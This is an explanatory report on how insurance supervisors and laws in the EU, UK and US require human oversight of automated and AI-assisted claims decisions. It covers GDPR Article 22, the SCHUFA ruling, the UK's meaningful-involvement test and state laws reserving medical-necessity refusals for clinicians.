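# Human oversight of automated claims decisions and AI agents in insurance: what supervisors expect insurers to demonstrate

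## How insurance claims are decided and who supervises the insurers

Human oversight of automated claims decisions means that people at an insurance company check, correct and answer for the software that helps decide customers' claims. A claims decision can be to pay, reduce, delay, investigate or refuse a claim. Insurers have used statistical models for parts of claims decisions for years. Many are now adding generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, and some are trying out AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps by choosing actions and using tools such as databases, messaging or payment systems. The public authorities that oversee insurers, called supervisors or regulators, have started to ask how people keep control of these systems.

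The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, works from the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model that scores claims for likely fraud fits this definition, but a fixed rule written by a programmer, such as "pay any windscreen claim under €300", probably does not, because it infers nothing. In its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), the IAIS conceded that no clear line separates AI systems from other models, and it advised insurers to consider whether models outside the definition carry the same risks.

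### From first notice to appeal

When a customer reports a household leak, which insurers call the first notice of loss, the insurer opens a file. A claims handler then checks whether the policy was in force that day, whether it covers leaks and whether an exclusion applies, for instance for a slow drip that the owner ignored. To investigate, the insurer gathers photographs, a plumber's report and perhaps the findings of a loss adjuster, a specialist who inspects damage. It then values the loss, often as the cost of repair less a deduction for wear and less the excess, the part of any loss that the customer has agreed to bear. The insurer also looks for signs of fraud, such as an invoice that has appeared in another file. Finally, it pays the claim in full, pays part of it or refuses it. The order varies, and a fraud warning on the first day can send the file to investigators before anyone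 has checked the cover.

An adverse decision is a claims decision that goes wholly or partly against the customer, such as a refusal or a low valuation. A customer who disagrees can ask the insurer to review the decision, then in many countries take the dispute to an ombudsman or another independent body, and after that go to court. Claims management remained the leading source of consumer complaints about insurance, according to Delano's *Over half of EU consumers find insurance, pension products poor value*, a news article on a report by the EU's insurance authority.

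Health insurance also involves prior authorisation, in which a doctor or patient asks the insurer to approve a treatment, scan or drug in advance and the insurer decides whether the policy covers it. This is one kind of coverage decision, the term for any decision on whether a policy covers something. The insurer often has to decide whether the treatment is medically necessary, which takes clinical judgement as well as a reading of the policy. In the United States, prior authorisation is part of "utilization management", the insurer's review of whether care is necessary and appropriate. A late payment can make up for most of the harm from a wrongly refused household claim, but a patient who is wrongly refused a treatment may go without it, and a successful appeal cannot undo the delay.

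### Where insurers use AI in claims

AI has reached most of these steps. The IAIS's examples include chatbots that help customers through the first notice of loss at any hour, systems that check invoices and doctors' notes, and systems that analyse images to speed up claims. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026), from the US regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adds fraud detection and utilization management to the list.

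The IAIS asked its members worldwide what they saw in their markets. Its *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2025), published that December, listed claims handling and fraud detection among the leading uses of generative AI, along with customer chatbots and complaints handling. Most supervisors rated adoption as "limited", which could mean a single insurer in the jurisdiction, and expected it to broaden. Insurers still made little use of self-learning, autonomous AI in dealing with customers. Several supervisors had no information on use cases, and the IAIS listed limited supervisory capacity and a lack of structured data collection among the possible reasons. Some of the "limited" ratings may therefore reflect gaps in supervisors' information.

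The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU agency for the sector, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. In the accompanying announcement, EIOPA (2026) reported that 64% of the use cases were back-office tools, for example to extract data from invoices, audio recordings or medical reports, and that 36% dealt with customers directly. Some 49% of the insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that AI agents account for 84 of 957 use cases, or about 9%, most of them at an early stage. Insurers expected to use agents more widely in claims, underwriting and fraud detection within three to five years.

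Both surveys understate the role of AI in claims in one respect, because their adoption figures cover generative AI and leave out the older machine-learning models that insurers were already running. A count of use cases also does not show how many claims pass through each one, so a tool that one team tests on fifty files counts the same as a tool that reads every invoice.

Supervisors and insurers sort these systems by how much a person still does. EIOPA describes tools at one end that work only when a person prompts them. Semi-autonomous assistants produce a complete output, such as a contract, that a person must still validate, and agents would run with little or no human intervention. The two terms that recur in this discussion are not equivalent, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal.

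With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a system reads a travel claim and drafts a refusal, but the insurer sends the letter only after a claims handler approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. An insurer might let software pay small windscreen claims within seconds while a claims manager watches the daily totals and can switch the payments off. The lawyers Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, interpret the European results as showing that human in the loop remains a core principle among insurers, with limited appetite for using AI agents in work with customers. Both terms describe a person's place in the process, not whether that person has the time or knowledge to notice a mistake.

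### Who supervises, and which texts bind

Insurance supervision is a national task. Germany has a single financial authority, BaFin, while Britain splits the work between the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' solvency, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how they treat customers. In the United States, each state supervises insurers through its own insurance department. These authorities can license, inspect and punish insurers, while international and regional bodies mainly write texts for them to use. The legal force of those texts varies a good deal.

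The IAIS is a voluntary association and has no power over any insurer. Its main text, *Insurance Core Principles and Common Framework* (2024), has three layers. Principle Statements set out what a jurisdiction must have in place. Standards set the high-level requirements a jurisdiction should meet to show that it observes a principle. Guidance explains the standards and imposes no requirements; in Guidance, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" only a suggestion. Even the standards are addressed to supervisors, typically in the form "the supervisor requires insurers to…", so they apply to insurers only through the law or rules of their own jurisdiction. The association's 2025 paper on AI ranks lower still. It is an application paper, a type that contains no new requirements, and the IAIS described it as support for applying the existing principles and warned against treating it as a checklist.

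EU regulations, such as the AI Act, apply to insurers directly. Directives take effect through national legislation, and they include Solvency II, the main law on insurers' capital and governance. EIOPA's guidelines and opinions have less force. National supervisors must make every effort to follow the guidelines and explain themselves if they do not, and opinions carry less weight still. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance advises national supervisors on how to interpret existing insurance law when an insurer uses AI, including on the responsibilities of boards.

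The United States has a similar gap between model documents and law. The NAIC, which brings together the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted principles on AI in 2020 and a model bulletin in 2023 that sets out expectations for governance, documentation, testing and the oversight of outside suppliers. In a bulletin, an insurance department explains how it interprets the law. The model bulletin has no effect in a state until the insurance department there issues a version of it, and the duties it describes come from existing statutes. Similarly, an NAIC model act becomes law only where a legislature enacts it. The NAIC wrote its March 2026 summary partly to argue against proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state oversight of AI, so its description of the states as "highly coordinated and consistent" is advocacy.

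A state can fine an insurer for breaking the state's claims law, but in practice no one can fine it for departing from IAIS guidance. The guidance is still a fair indication of what an examiner will want to see first.

### What a supervisor can do

Supervisors' least intrusive tools are for gathering information. They include market surveys, meetings with individual insurers and question banks, which are standard sets of questions that let different teams examine companies in the same way. Question banks have no legal force of their own, but a poor answer can lead to closer scrutiny. The IAIS is developing question banks on AI for its members only, so insurers will not see the questions in advance. In the United States, the NAIC reported in March 2026 that regulators were piloting an evaluation tool to support examinations.

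An examination is a formal inspection in which the supervisor can demand documents and case files. Under the IAIS principles, the supervisor sets the scope and work programme, normally gives notice but may arrive without it, and can bring in independent experts. An inspection can cover the whole company or one process, and a supervisor can run the same targeted inspection across several insurers, which is called a thematic review. To judge whether customers are treated fairly, inspectors can review the handling and timing of claims, along with complaints, disputes and litigation. They can also test the insurer's internal controls themselves. Afterwards the supervisor should put its findings and the required actions in writing.

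In *Handling of medical insurance claims*, Hong Kong's Insurance Authority listed practices it would expect to see when it inspects medical claims handling. It drew them from its own casework and from the IAIS's international standard on claims.

Supervisory measures escalate when an insurer falls short. Under the IAIS guidance, a supervisor should have the power to make an insurer change its business practices, to withhold approval for new activities, and to end or alter the insurer's relationship with an outsourced provider. The supervisor imposes sanctions when the insurer has broken a requirement. The list doesn't mention AI, but a supervisor with those powers could presumably order an insurer to stop using a supplier's claims model.

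Supervisors give riskier systems more scrutiny. The IAIS expects closer supervision of a system that determines payouts than of one that retrieves documents, particularly where the customers are private individuals. One of its criteria for rating a system's risk is how much people take part in the final decision. It also accepts that more human oversight may, in certain circumstances, compensate when an insurer cannot fully explain how a system reaches its results.

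### Duties that apply whoever decides

Most of the rules that supervisors can enforce in this area predate the technology. Under Standard 19.10 of the core principles, supervisors require insurers to handle claims "in a timely, fair and transparent manner". Insurers should also follow the accompanying IAIS guidance by documenting every step from claim to settlement, keeping claimants informed, and explaining in plain language any factor that lowers a payment or leads to a refusal. Fair assessment also depends on avoiding conflicts of interest and on competent staff who receive continuing training. An insurer that outsources claims handling remains ultimately responsible for it. The claims guidance does not mention software, and its provision on trained staff is harder to apply to a model than to a human handler.

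In the United States, the NAIC says that state insurance laws apply in the same way whether a human, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. For claims, the most important of these laws are the unfair claims practices statutes. Most states have enacted some version of the NAIC's model act, which lists refusing to pay a claim without a reasonable investigation as an unfair practice but does not define "reasonable". An examiner would probably ask what the insurer looked at before it refused, and a model's score would be a weak answer if nothing in the file showed that anyone or anything had examined the facts of the loss.

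The model act also sets a threshold: an insurer commits a violation only when it acts flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the act, or when it engages in the prohibited conduct often enough to indicate a general business practice. A single careless refusal by a handler will rarely meet the second test. An automated error meets it more easily, because a system that misreads an exclusion will misread it in every file where the exclusion comes up, and a few weeks of ordinary business can produce the pattern that an examiner looks for.

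## When an AI system makes a claims decision and when it only shapes one

Claims law treats a refusal the same way whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under European and British data protection law, however, some duties apply only when a machine made the decision by itself, and the customer then has rights that would not exist if a claims handler had refused the same claim. An insurer therefore has to know which of its systems make decisions by themselves. The answer is clear for few claims systems, because most produce a score, an estimate or a summary that a person then uses.

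### The EU test: Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only if all three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has such an effect. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour.

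The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so it binds a company even if no customer invokes it. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Companies that rely on the contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention. The rule is stricter for health data, where the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

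Claims decisions seem to fit the contract exception, since paying claims is how an insurer performs its side of the policy. It is less clear that automating the decision is necessary. Insurers settled claims by hand for a long time, and a regulator could fairly argue that automation is only quicker and cheaper. Even if automation were necessary, the contract exception would not be enough for an injury claim that depends on medical records.

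The leading case on what counts as a decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, so she appealed to a German court, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

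The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. To assess the score's effect, it relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role". The judges also thought that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score whose workings it did not know.

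The ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. The pattern of outcomes was enough for the Court, which did not examine how carefully the bank's staff looked at each application. If an insurer's handlers follow a score in nearly every file, its own statistics could be used as evidence that the score makes the decision.

However, SCHUFA involved two companies, so extending it to a score that an insurer both calculates and uses is an inference. The Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on the number of companies, but its concern about a gap in legal protection does, at least in part, because an insurer that runs its own model can explain it. Yet if a handler's signature took the refusal outside Article 22, the customer would lose the specific right to information about the logic of an automated decision, leaving much the same gap within one company.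 A fraud score from an outside supplier is closer to the facts of the case.

Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the member states' draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the redesign of the article, a reversal EDRi welcomed. By June 2026 the proposal was on its way to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Article 22 and the SCHUFA reading continue to apply unless the legislators agree otherwise.

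### The UK test: meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare particular kinds of case to have or lack meaningful human involvement.

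The UK's data protection reform has changed the rules for automated decisions more than it has changed what counts as one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British insurer may now let software refuse a claim for a stolen bicycle, as long as the insurer informs the customer and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. To automate a decision that rests even partly on health data, such as one on a physiotherapy claim, the insurer still needs the customer's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal need combined with a substantial public interest. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*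 points out that the new articles are not retroactive, so older decisions fall under the old rule.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), draft guidance published on 31 March 2026, gives most of the detail on human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The person involved should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data and factors behind it. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough because they leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The involvement must also come before the insurer applies the decision to the customer, so a handler who looks at the file only after a complaint does not count. The engineer who designed the system and a clerk who only enters the data do not count either.

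The ICO also narrows the term "decision". A system that merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, makes no decision, because the person decided in advance. A system that applies a rule to pay every windscreen claim under a fixed sum would presumably make no decision either. A system that evaluates personal information to reach its result does make a decision, whether or not it uses AI. The draft lists the "provision or denial of insurance" among the financial circumstances to consider when judging how significant the effect is.

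Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the ICO's early view that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. That view predates the Act, but the 2026 draft also requires active involvement rather than a "token gesture". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

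None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the ICO's *List of guidance in development* gives winter 2026 for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an Information Commission's Office report on online advertising, still described the guidance as forthcoming in mid-November. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, probably not before 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

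British courts may take account of SCHUFA but need not follow it, because it is an EU ruling made after 2020, and the article it interprets no longer exists in British law. Heavy reliance on a score would still matter in Britain, as evidence that the human involvement was not meaningful.

### The EU AI Act's narrower scope

The EU AI Act instead classifies uses of AI by their purpose, whatever part a person plays in them. Its list of high-risk uses, which carry duties including human oversight, includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The list covers a model that sets the premium for a health policy but not one that refuses a hospital bill under the same policy. Most claims systems therefore fall outside the high-risk category, including all ordinary motor and household claims tools.

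Human involvement matters under one exception, which lets a listed system avoid the high-risk label if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exception does not apply to listed systems that profile people.

The list might cover some claims work in two cases, though neither is settled. It also includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and healthcare, which might cover an insurer that administers a statutory health scheme. A life insurer that rechecks a customer's original health answers after a death is arguably assessing the risk a second time, though it does so to decide a claim.

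The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposed GDPR changes, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

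### Human involvement as one factor among several

Insurance supervisors have mostly avoided a strict line between systems that make a claims decision and systems that only shape one. The IAIS treats a person's part in the final decision as only one of the criteria for rating a system's risk. The NAIC's model bulletin similarly calls for controls in proportion to the risk to consumers. The factors it lists include the nature of the decisions, the type and degree of potential harm, the extent of human involvement in the final decision, how well the insurer can explain outcomes to the consumer, and how far it relies on outside suppliers. The bulletin covers systems that inform or support a decision as well as systems that make one.

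Under this approach, an insurer gains little by adding a signature at the end of an automated process, because the signature improves one factor without reducing the potential harm. The weakness is that the insurer makes the initial assessment itself, and no rating gives customers any rights. Data protection law does give customers definite rights, but they depend on a threshold that a company can try to stay just below.

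The four cases below are hypothetical, and their results are inferences from the texts, since no court or supervisor appears to have decided one quite like them. All four fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list, apart from the borderline situations above, but the other tests give differing answers. Much depends on which decision is examined first, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a company that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge the human involvement too.

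### A fraud score that only sends a claim to a slow queue

A family claims €9,000 after a burst pipe. A fraud model gives the claim a high score and routes it to investigators, who take seven weeks to reach it. An investigator reads the file, finds nothing wrong and pays in full.

The claims decisions in question include decisions to delay or investigate as well as decisions to pay. A person made the payment decision, as the insurer will say, but nobody at the insurer decided on the seven-week delay. Under the EU test, the routing is certainly automated and probably a decision, so the question is whether the delay affects the family significantly. It probably does when their house is flooded, though a seven-week wait for a replacement suitcase probably would not. Under SCHUFA, the score could also count as the decision to refuse if investigators refused flagged claims in almost all cases,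 even though an investigator signed each letter.

The British draft leads to the same result more directly. The ICO gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency, which it classes as automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved. It also says that automatically freezing a bank account for suspected fraud can be a significant decision. An insurance queue is less urgent than an emergency ward, but it works the same way, and the investigator's later work would not fix the problem because it comes after the delay. The draft also advises companies that cannot reliably tell which people are significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone. For a fraud queue, that could mean telling every customer in it that software put them there, which fraud teams will resist.

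The same system looks less serious under the IAIS and NAIC factors because a person makes the final decision on payment. To find the harm, a supervisor would have to check how long the queue is and how many honest customers are in it.

### A repair estimate that staff may change but rarely do

A driver sends photographs of a dented door. The system estimates the repair at €1,850, and a handler who can change the figure approves it. Handlers approve 98 out of 100 estimates unchanged.

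Handlers accept the estimate in almost all cases, which supports the argument from SCHUFA that the estimate is itself the decision. But the rate of agreement would be just as high if the tool were very good and handlers checked every photograph. SCHUFA offers little help in telling careful review from routine acceptance, because the Court looked at the influence of the score and not at the quality of the review. The insurer could also argue that, unlike the credit score, the estimate evaluates a car door and not a person. This argument is not conclusive, because Article 22(1) also covers automated processing that is not profiling, but the analogy with SCHUFA weakens as a system moves further from judging people. The sum also matters, since an estimate that is €60 too low is hard to call significant, but one that writes off a car its owner needs for work may well be.

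Under British law, whether a decision is solely automated depends on the handler's involvement. If she opens the photographs, knows where the tool tends to go wrong and has the authority to raise the figure, her involvement is meaningful even in a month when she changes nothing. Similarly, the ICO treats a warning for lateness as a human decision when a personnel manager reviews the records of an automated clocking-in system before issuing it. If the handler only clicks through a list of figures, the estimate is solely automated. An insurer that says its handlers are meaningfully involved has to be able to prove it, and the draft asks companies to record how the person was involved.

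The two data protection tests are therefore most likely to give different answers when an attentive handler nearly always agrees with the system's estimate. Her review keeps the decision human in Britain, but in the EU it can still be argued that the estimate determines the outcome. A finding that the decision is automated would also restrict the insurer more in the EU, where it would need one of the exceptions to the prohibition. In Britain, it could continue with safeguards in place if no health data were involved.

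Supervisors applying the IAIS or NAIC factors do not have to choose between the descriptions. On paper this is a human in the loop, and supervisors can ask whether the practice matches, which the section on effective review discusses.

### Automatic payment, with people handling everything else

An insurer lets a model approve simple travel claims and pay them within a minute. The model cannot refuse a claim, and every claim it does not approve goes to a handler.

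The wording of both Article 22(1) and its British replacement probably covers automated decisions to pay a claim. Neither provision limits legal effects to harmful ones, and paying a claim discharges a contractual debt. The British Act's parallel provisions for law enforcement refer to an "adverse" legal effect, and the absence of that word from the general provision supports this reading. If so, a British insurer would owe safeguards even to customers who have nothing to challenge, though enforcement against an insurer that pays claims in full seems unlikely.

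An approved claim may not be paid in full. If the model accepts a €400 claim but pays €290 after a deduction for wear, it has made an adverse decision, even if the insurer's records list the claim as approved. An insurer that describes its automation as "approvals only" should check what the model decides about the amount.

The claims the model does not approve are harder to classify. A handler decides each of them, which meets the British test if the handler's review is genuine, and the EU test unless handlers refuse nearly every claim the model did not approve. But the handler knows that the model did not approve the claim and may be suspicious of it from the start. The design is still a sensible response to laws that allow only a qualified person to refuse a claim, which the next section covers.

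Supervisory guidance can be the stricter of the two approaches here. The IAIS's closer scrutiny of payout systems applies whichever way they decide. Solvency supervisors also have a reason to care, because a model that pays too readily loses the insurer money in thousands of small amounts. The NAIC factors centre on harm to consumers, so full payments would rank low under them.

### A summary that leaves out a favourable document

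A woman claims on a policy that replaces her income during illness. A generative AI tool condenses her 140-page file to one page for the claims handler and omits a specialist's letter that supports her claim. The handler reads the summary, concludes that the evidence is weak and refuses the claim.

No system recommended anything here, and on an ordinary reading of Article 22 the handler made the decision. A lawyer arguing otherwise would have to claim that choosing what to include is itself an evaluation of the claimant, and that the handler drew strongly on it. The second claim is easy to show because the handler had read nothing else, but the first would extend SCHUFA well beyond numerical scores.

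In its draft guidance, the ICO says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely in most cases to have a significant effect, which leaves the summary outside the rules. The refusal has to be assessed separately, and there the ICO expects the person involved to take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based. If that means the file, the handler failed to do so and her involvement may not have been meaningful. If it means the summary, she did what the draft requires. It would help if the final guidance settled this. Because the file contains health data, a finding that the refusal was solely automated would make it unlawful in Britain unless the insurer met one of the strict conditions, and much the same would follow in the EU.

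Guidance that ranks systems by function is likely to miss this case too, because a summariser looks much like document retrieval, which the IAIS ranks low. The NAIC factors work better in principle because they also cover systems that only inform a decision. But they help only if the insurer recognised, when it made its assessment, that people would read the summary instead of the file.

Ordinary claims law gives the clearest answer. Where a state has adopted the NAIC's model act, an examiner can ask whether the insurer investigated reasonably before it refused the claim, and can find the unread letter in the file. For that question, it does not matter whether the tool or the handler overlooked the letter.

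## Refusals that the law reserves for a qualified person

US state legislatures have gone beyond supervisors' guidance on refusals of care as medically unnecessary. Their laws specify who must make these refusals, and some bar software from making them. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with rules on AI in coverage or utilization decisions. The wording of these rules varies so much that a process that complies in Nebraska could break the law in Texas.

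The requirement for a clinician predates concerns about AI. California Assembly staff, analysing the bill that became the state's AI law, noted that existing law already gave decisions on medical necessity to licensed physicians and other competent health professionals. A Minnesota statute, which the legislature has since considered amending, requires a physician to "review and make the adverse determination" whenever the review organisation has concluded that a refusal is appropriate. The physician therefore acts after the organisation has reached its conclusion, and most insurers would use an AI system in the same way, with the physician acting after the system.

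### Who must refuse, and how

California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, and later acts in Maryland and Colorado follow many of its clauses closely. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the enacted text, which covers requests that an insurer reviews before, during or after treatment. Only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the request, may deny or modify it for reasons of medical necessity. Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground, even in part. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. An insurer's written refusal to the provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

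The word "delay" could be important if a model sends expensive scan requests to a slow queue because the scans look unnecessary. An examiner could argue that the software has delayed care on grounds of medical necessity.

Another sentence in the act reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. This more naturally refers only to decisions to deny, delay or modify care, because the sentence follows a ban on those actions and the act elsewhere lets ordinary staff approve requests. Read literally, it would also cover approvals, since approving care involves determining that it is necessary.

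The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, does not mention AI. It requires a health insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer refuses a provider's claim or a prior authorisation request as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An earlier House version banned AI from refusing care and had the phrase "unprofessional conduct" in its heading, presumably as a threat to clinicians who skipped the review. The enacted version contains neither the ban nor the phrase. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) nevertheless presents the act, which the association introduced, as a prohibition on AI as the final decision-maker.

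The enacted wording covers cases that an AI ban would miss, such as a nurse's recommendation or a contractor's checklist that the director adopts without thinking. It is also weaker than the association's description, because "solely" allows the director to start from a machine's draft. The act gives the job to one officer and does not provide for delegation, which could be awkward for an insurer that refuses thousands of requests a month.

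Texas has the broadest ban on software, at least on its face. Under SB 815, as the Texas Legislature passed it in 2025, a firm that reviews care for insurers may not use an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The definition covers any algorithm that uses data analysis to make or recommend decisions, whether or not it involves AI. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have stopped firms from using such a system even to "suggest" or "recommend" a refusal. Insurers can argue that the legislature removed those words to permit recommendations. But a system whose recommendations the doctor nearly always adopts has arguably made the decision in part. The act doesn't settle this question, which is close to the one in SCHUFA. It does exempt administrative support and fraud detection, so a fraud model may still flag a hospital bill.

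Maryland's position is similarly unclear. Under the third-reading text of the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025), software may not "deny, delay or modify" health care services, and the ban is not limited to decisions about medical necessity. But the same bill requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used such a tool in adverse decisions, which only makes sense if a tool can contribute to one. The Maryland General Assembly records the act as in force since October 2025.

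Most of the other states prohibit refusals that rest on AI alone. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) requires a physician to make adverse prior authorisation decisions, or a clinical peer of the requesting provider if that provider isn't a physician. It also prohibits refusals whose "sole basis" is an AI-based algorithm. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) bars refusals issued solely on an AI system's output without a competent clinician's "review and approval". It applies from January 2027, unless a referendum petition against it succeeds.

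Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Washington have passed similar rules this year, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Georgia's act expressly allows AI to take part in decisions (National Law Review, 2026). Utah instead followed Arizona in imposing a duty of independent medical judgment that prohibits sole reliance on any other source, including AI (PYMNTS, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, 2026).

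| Act | Refusals covered | Who must refuse | Rule on the review or the software | Sanctions and checks in the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Medical necessity, before, during or after care | Licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; reviewer considers the individual case | Administrative penalty for each failure; regular inspection |
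| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical necessity, claims and prior authorisation | Medical director | "Individually review", with independent medical judgment | None of its own |
| Texas SB 815 | Care judged unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | Left to existing Texas law | No automated system may refuse "wholly or partly" | Commissioner may audit at any time |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Prior authorisation | Physician, or clinical peer in some cases | AI not the "sole basis" | Audit; a late decision counts as approval |
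| Colorado HB 26-1139 | Medical necessity | Competent licensed clinician or other regulated professional | No refusal solely on AI output without "human review and approval" | Written disclosure of the oversight process; audit logs |

Specific penalties are rare. California is the exception, and a wilful violation by a health care service plan there would also be a crime, according to the digest of the bill (California Legislature, 2025). In Arizona the insurance department would have to rely on its general powers. In Nebraska, care counts as authorised without any action by a supervisor if the reviewer misses the deadline, which is 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others. Nebraska also forbids paying review firms or rewarding individual reviewers by the volume of their refusals, which may do as much for the quality of review as the clause on algorithms does.

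### Property, motor and other claims

None of these acts applies to a refused motor or household claim. Within health insurance, Illinois has extended the idea to downcoding, where an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed, but its act excludes workers' compensation.

Florida came closest to a general rule. House Bill 527 would have covered most lines of insurance, along with workers' compensation and health maintenance organisations, according to committee staff in the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). Insurers could have used AI to help process claims and recommend refusals. But a "qualified human professional", someone with legal authority to adjust or deny claims, would have had to analyse the claim independently of the software, check the software's output and decide that the policy did not require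 payment. The insurer would also have had to record who made the decision, when and why, including anything the software contributed. For workers' compensation carriers, the bill set fines of up to $2,500 for a non-wilful violation and up to $20,000 for a wilful one.

The Florida House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate's Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). The Associated Industries of Florida's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) shows that the business lobby had opposed it. A software vendor's claim that Florida enacted such a law in 2025 is therefore wrong. House staff wrote in February 2026 that the state's insurance code did not regulate insurers' use of AI.

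A lack of AI in these lines doesn't explain the gap. The same staff analysis cites NAIC surveys in which 88% of 193 motor insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used or planned to use AI or machine learning, including to estimate settlement values. Legislators probably acted on medical refusals first because doctors lobbied for it, and because doctors were already licensed, had a duty to patients and could take the decision. Loss adjusters are licensed too, but the public gives their licences less weight.

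### Medicare Advantage and the WISeR pilot

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so the state acts above give their members little protection.

The federal regulation on who may refuse care is binding but has no provisions specific to AI. If a plan expects to refuse care wholly or partly as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs expertise in the relevant field of medicine and a current, unrestricted licence, but need not share the treating doctor's specialty. Plans must also base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations.

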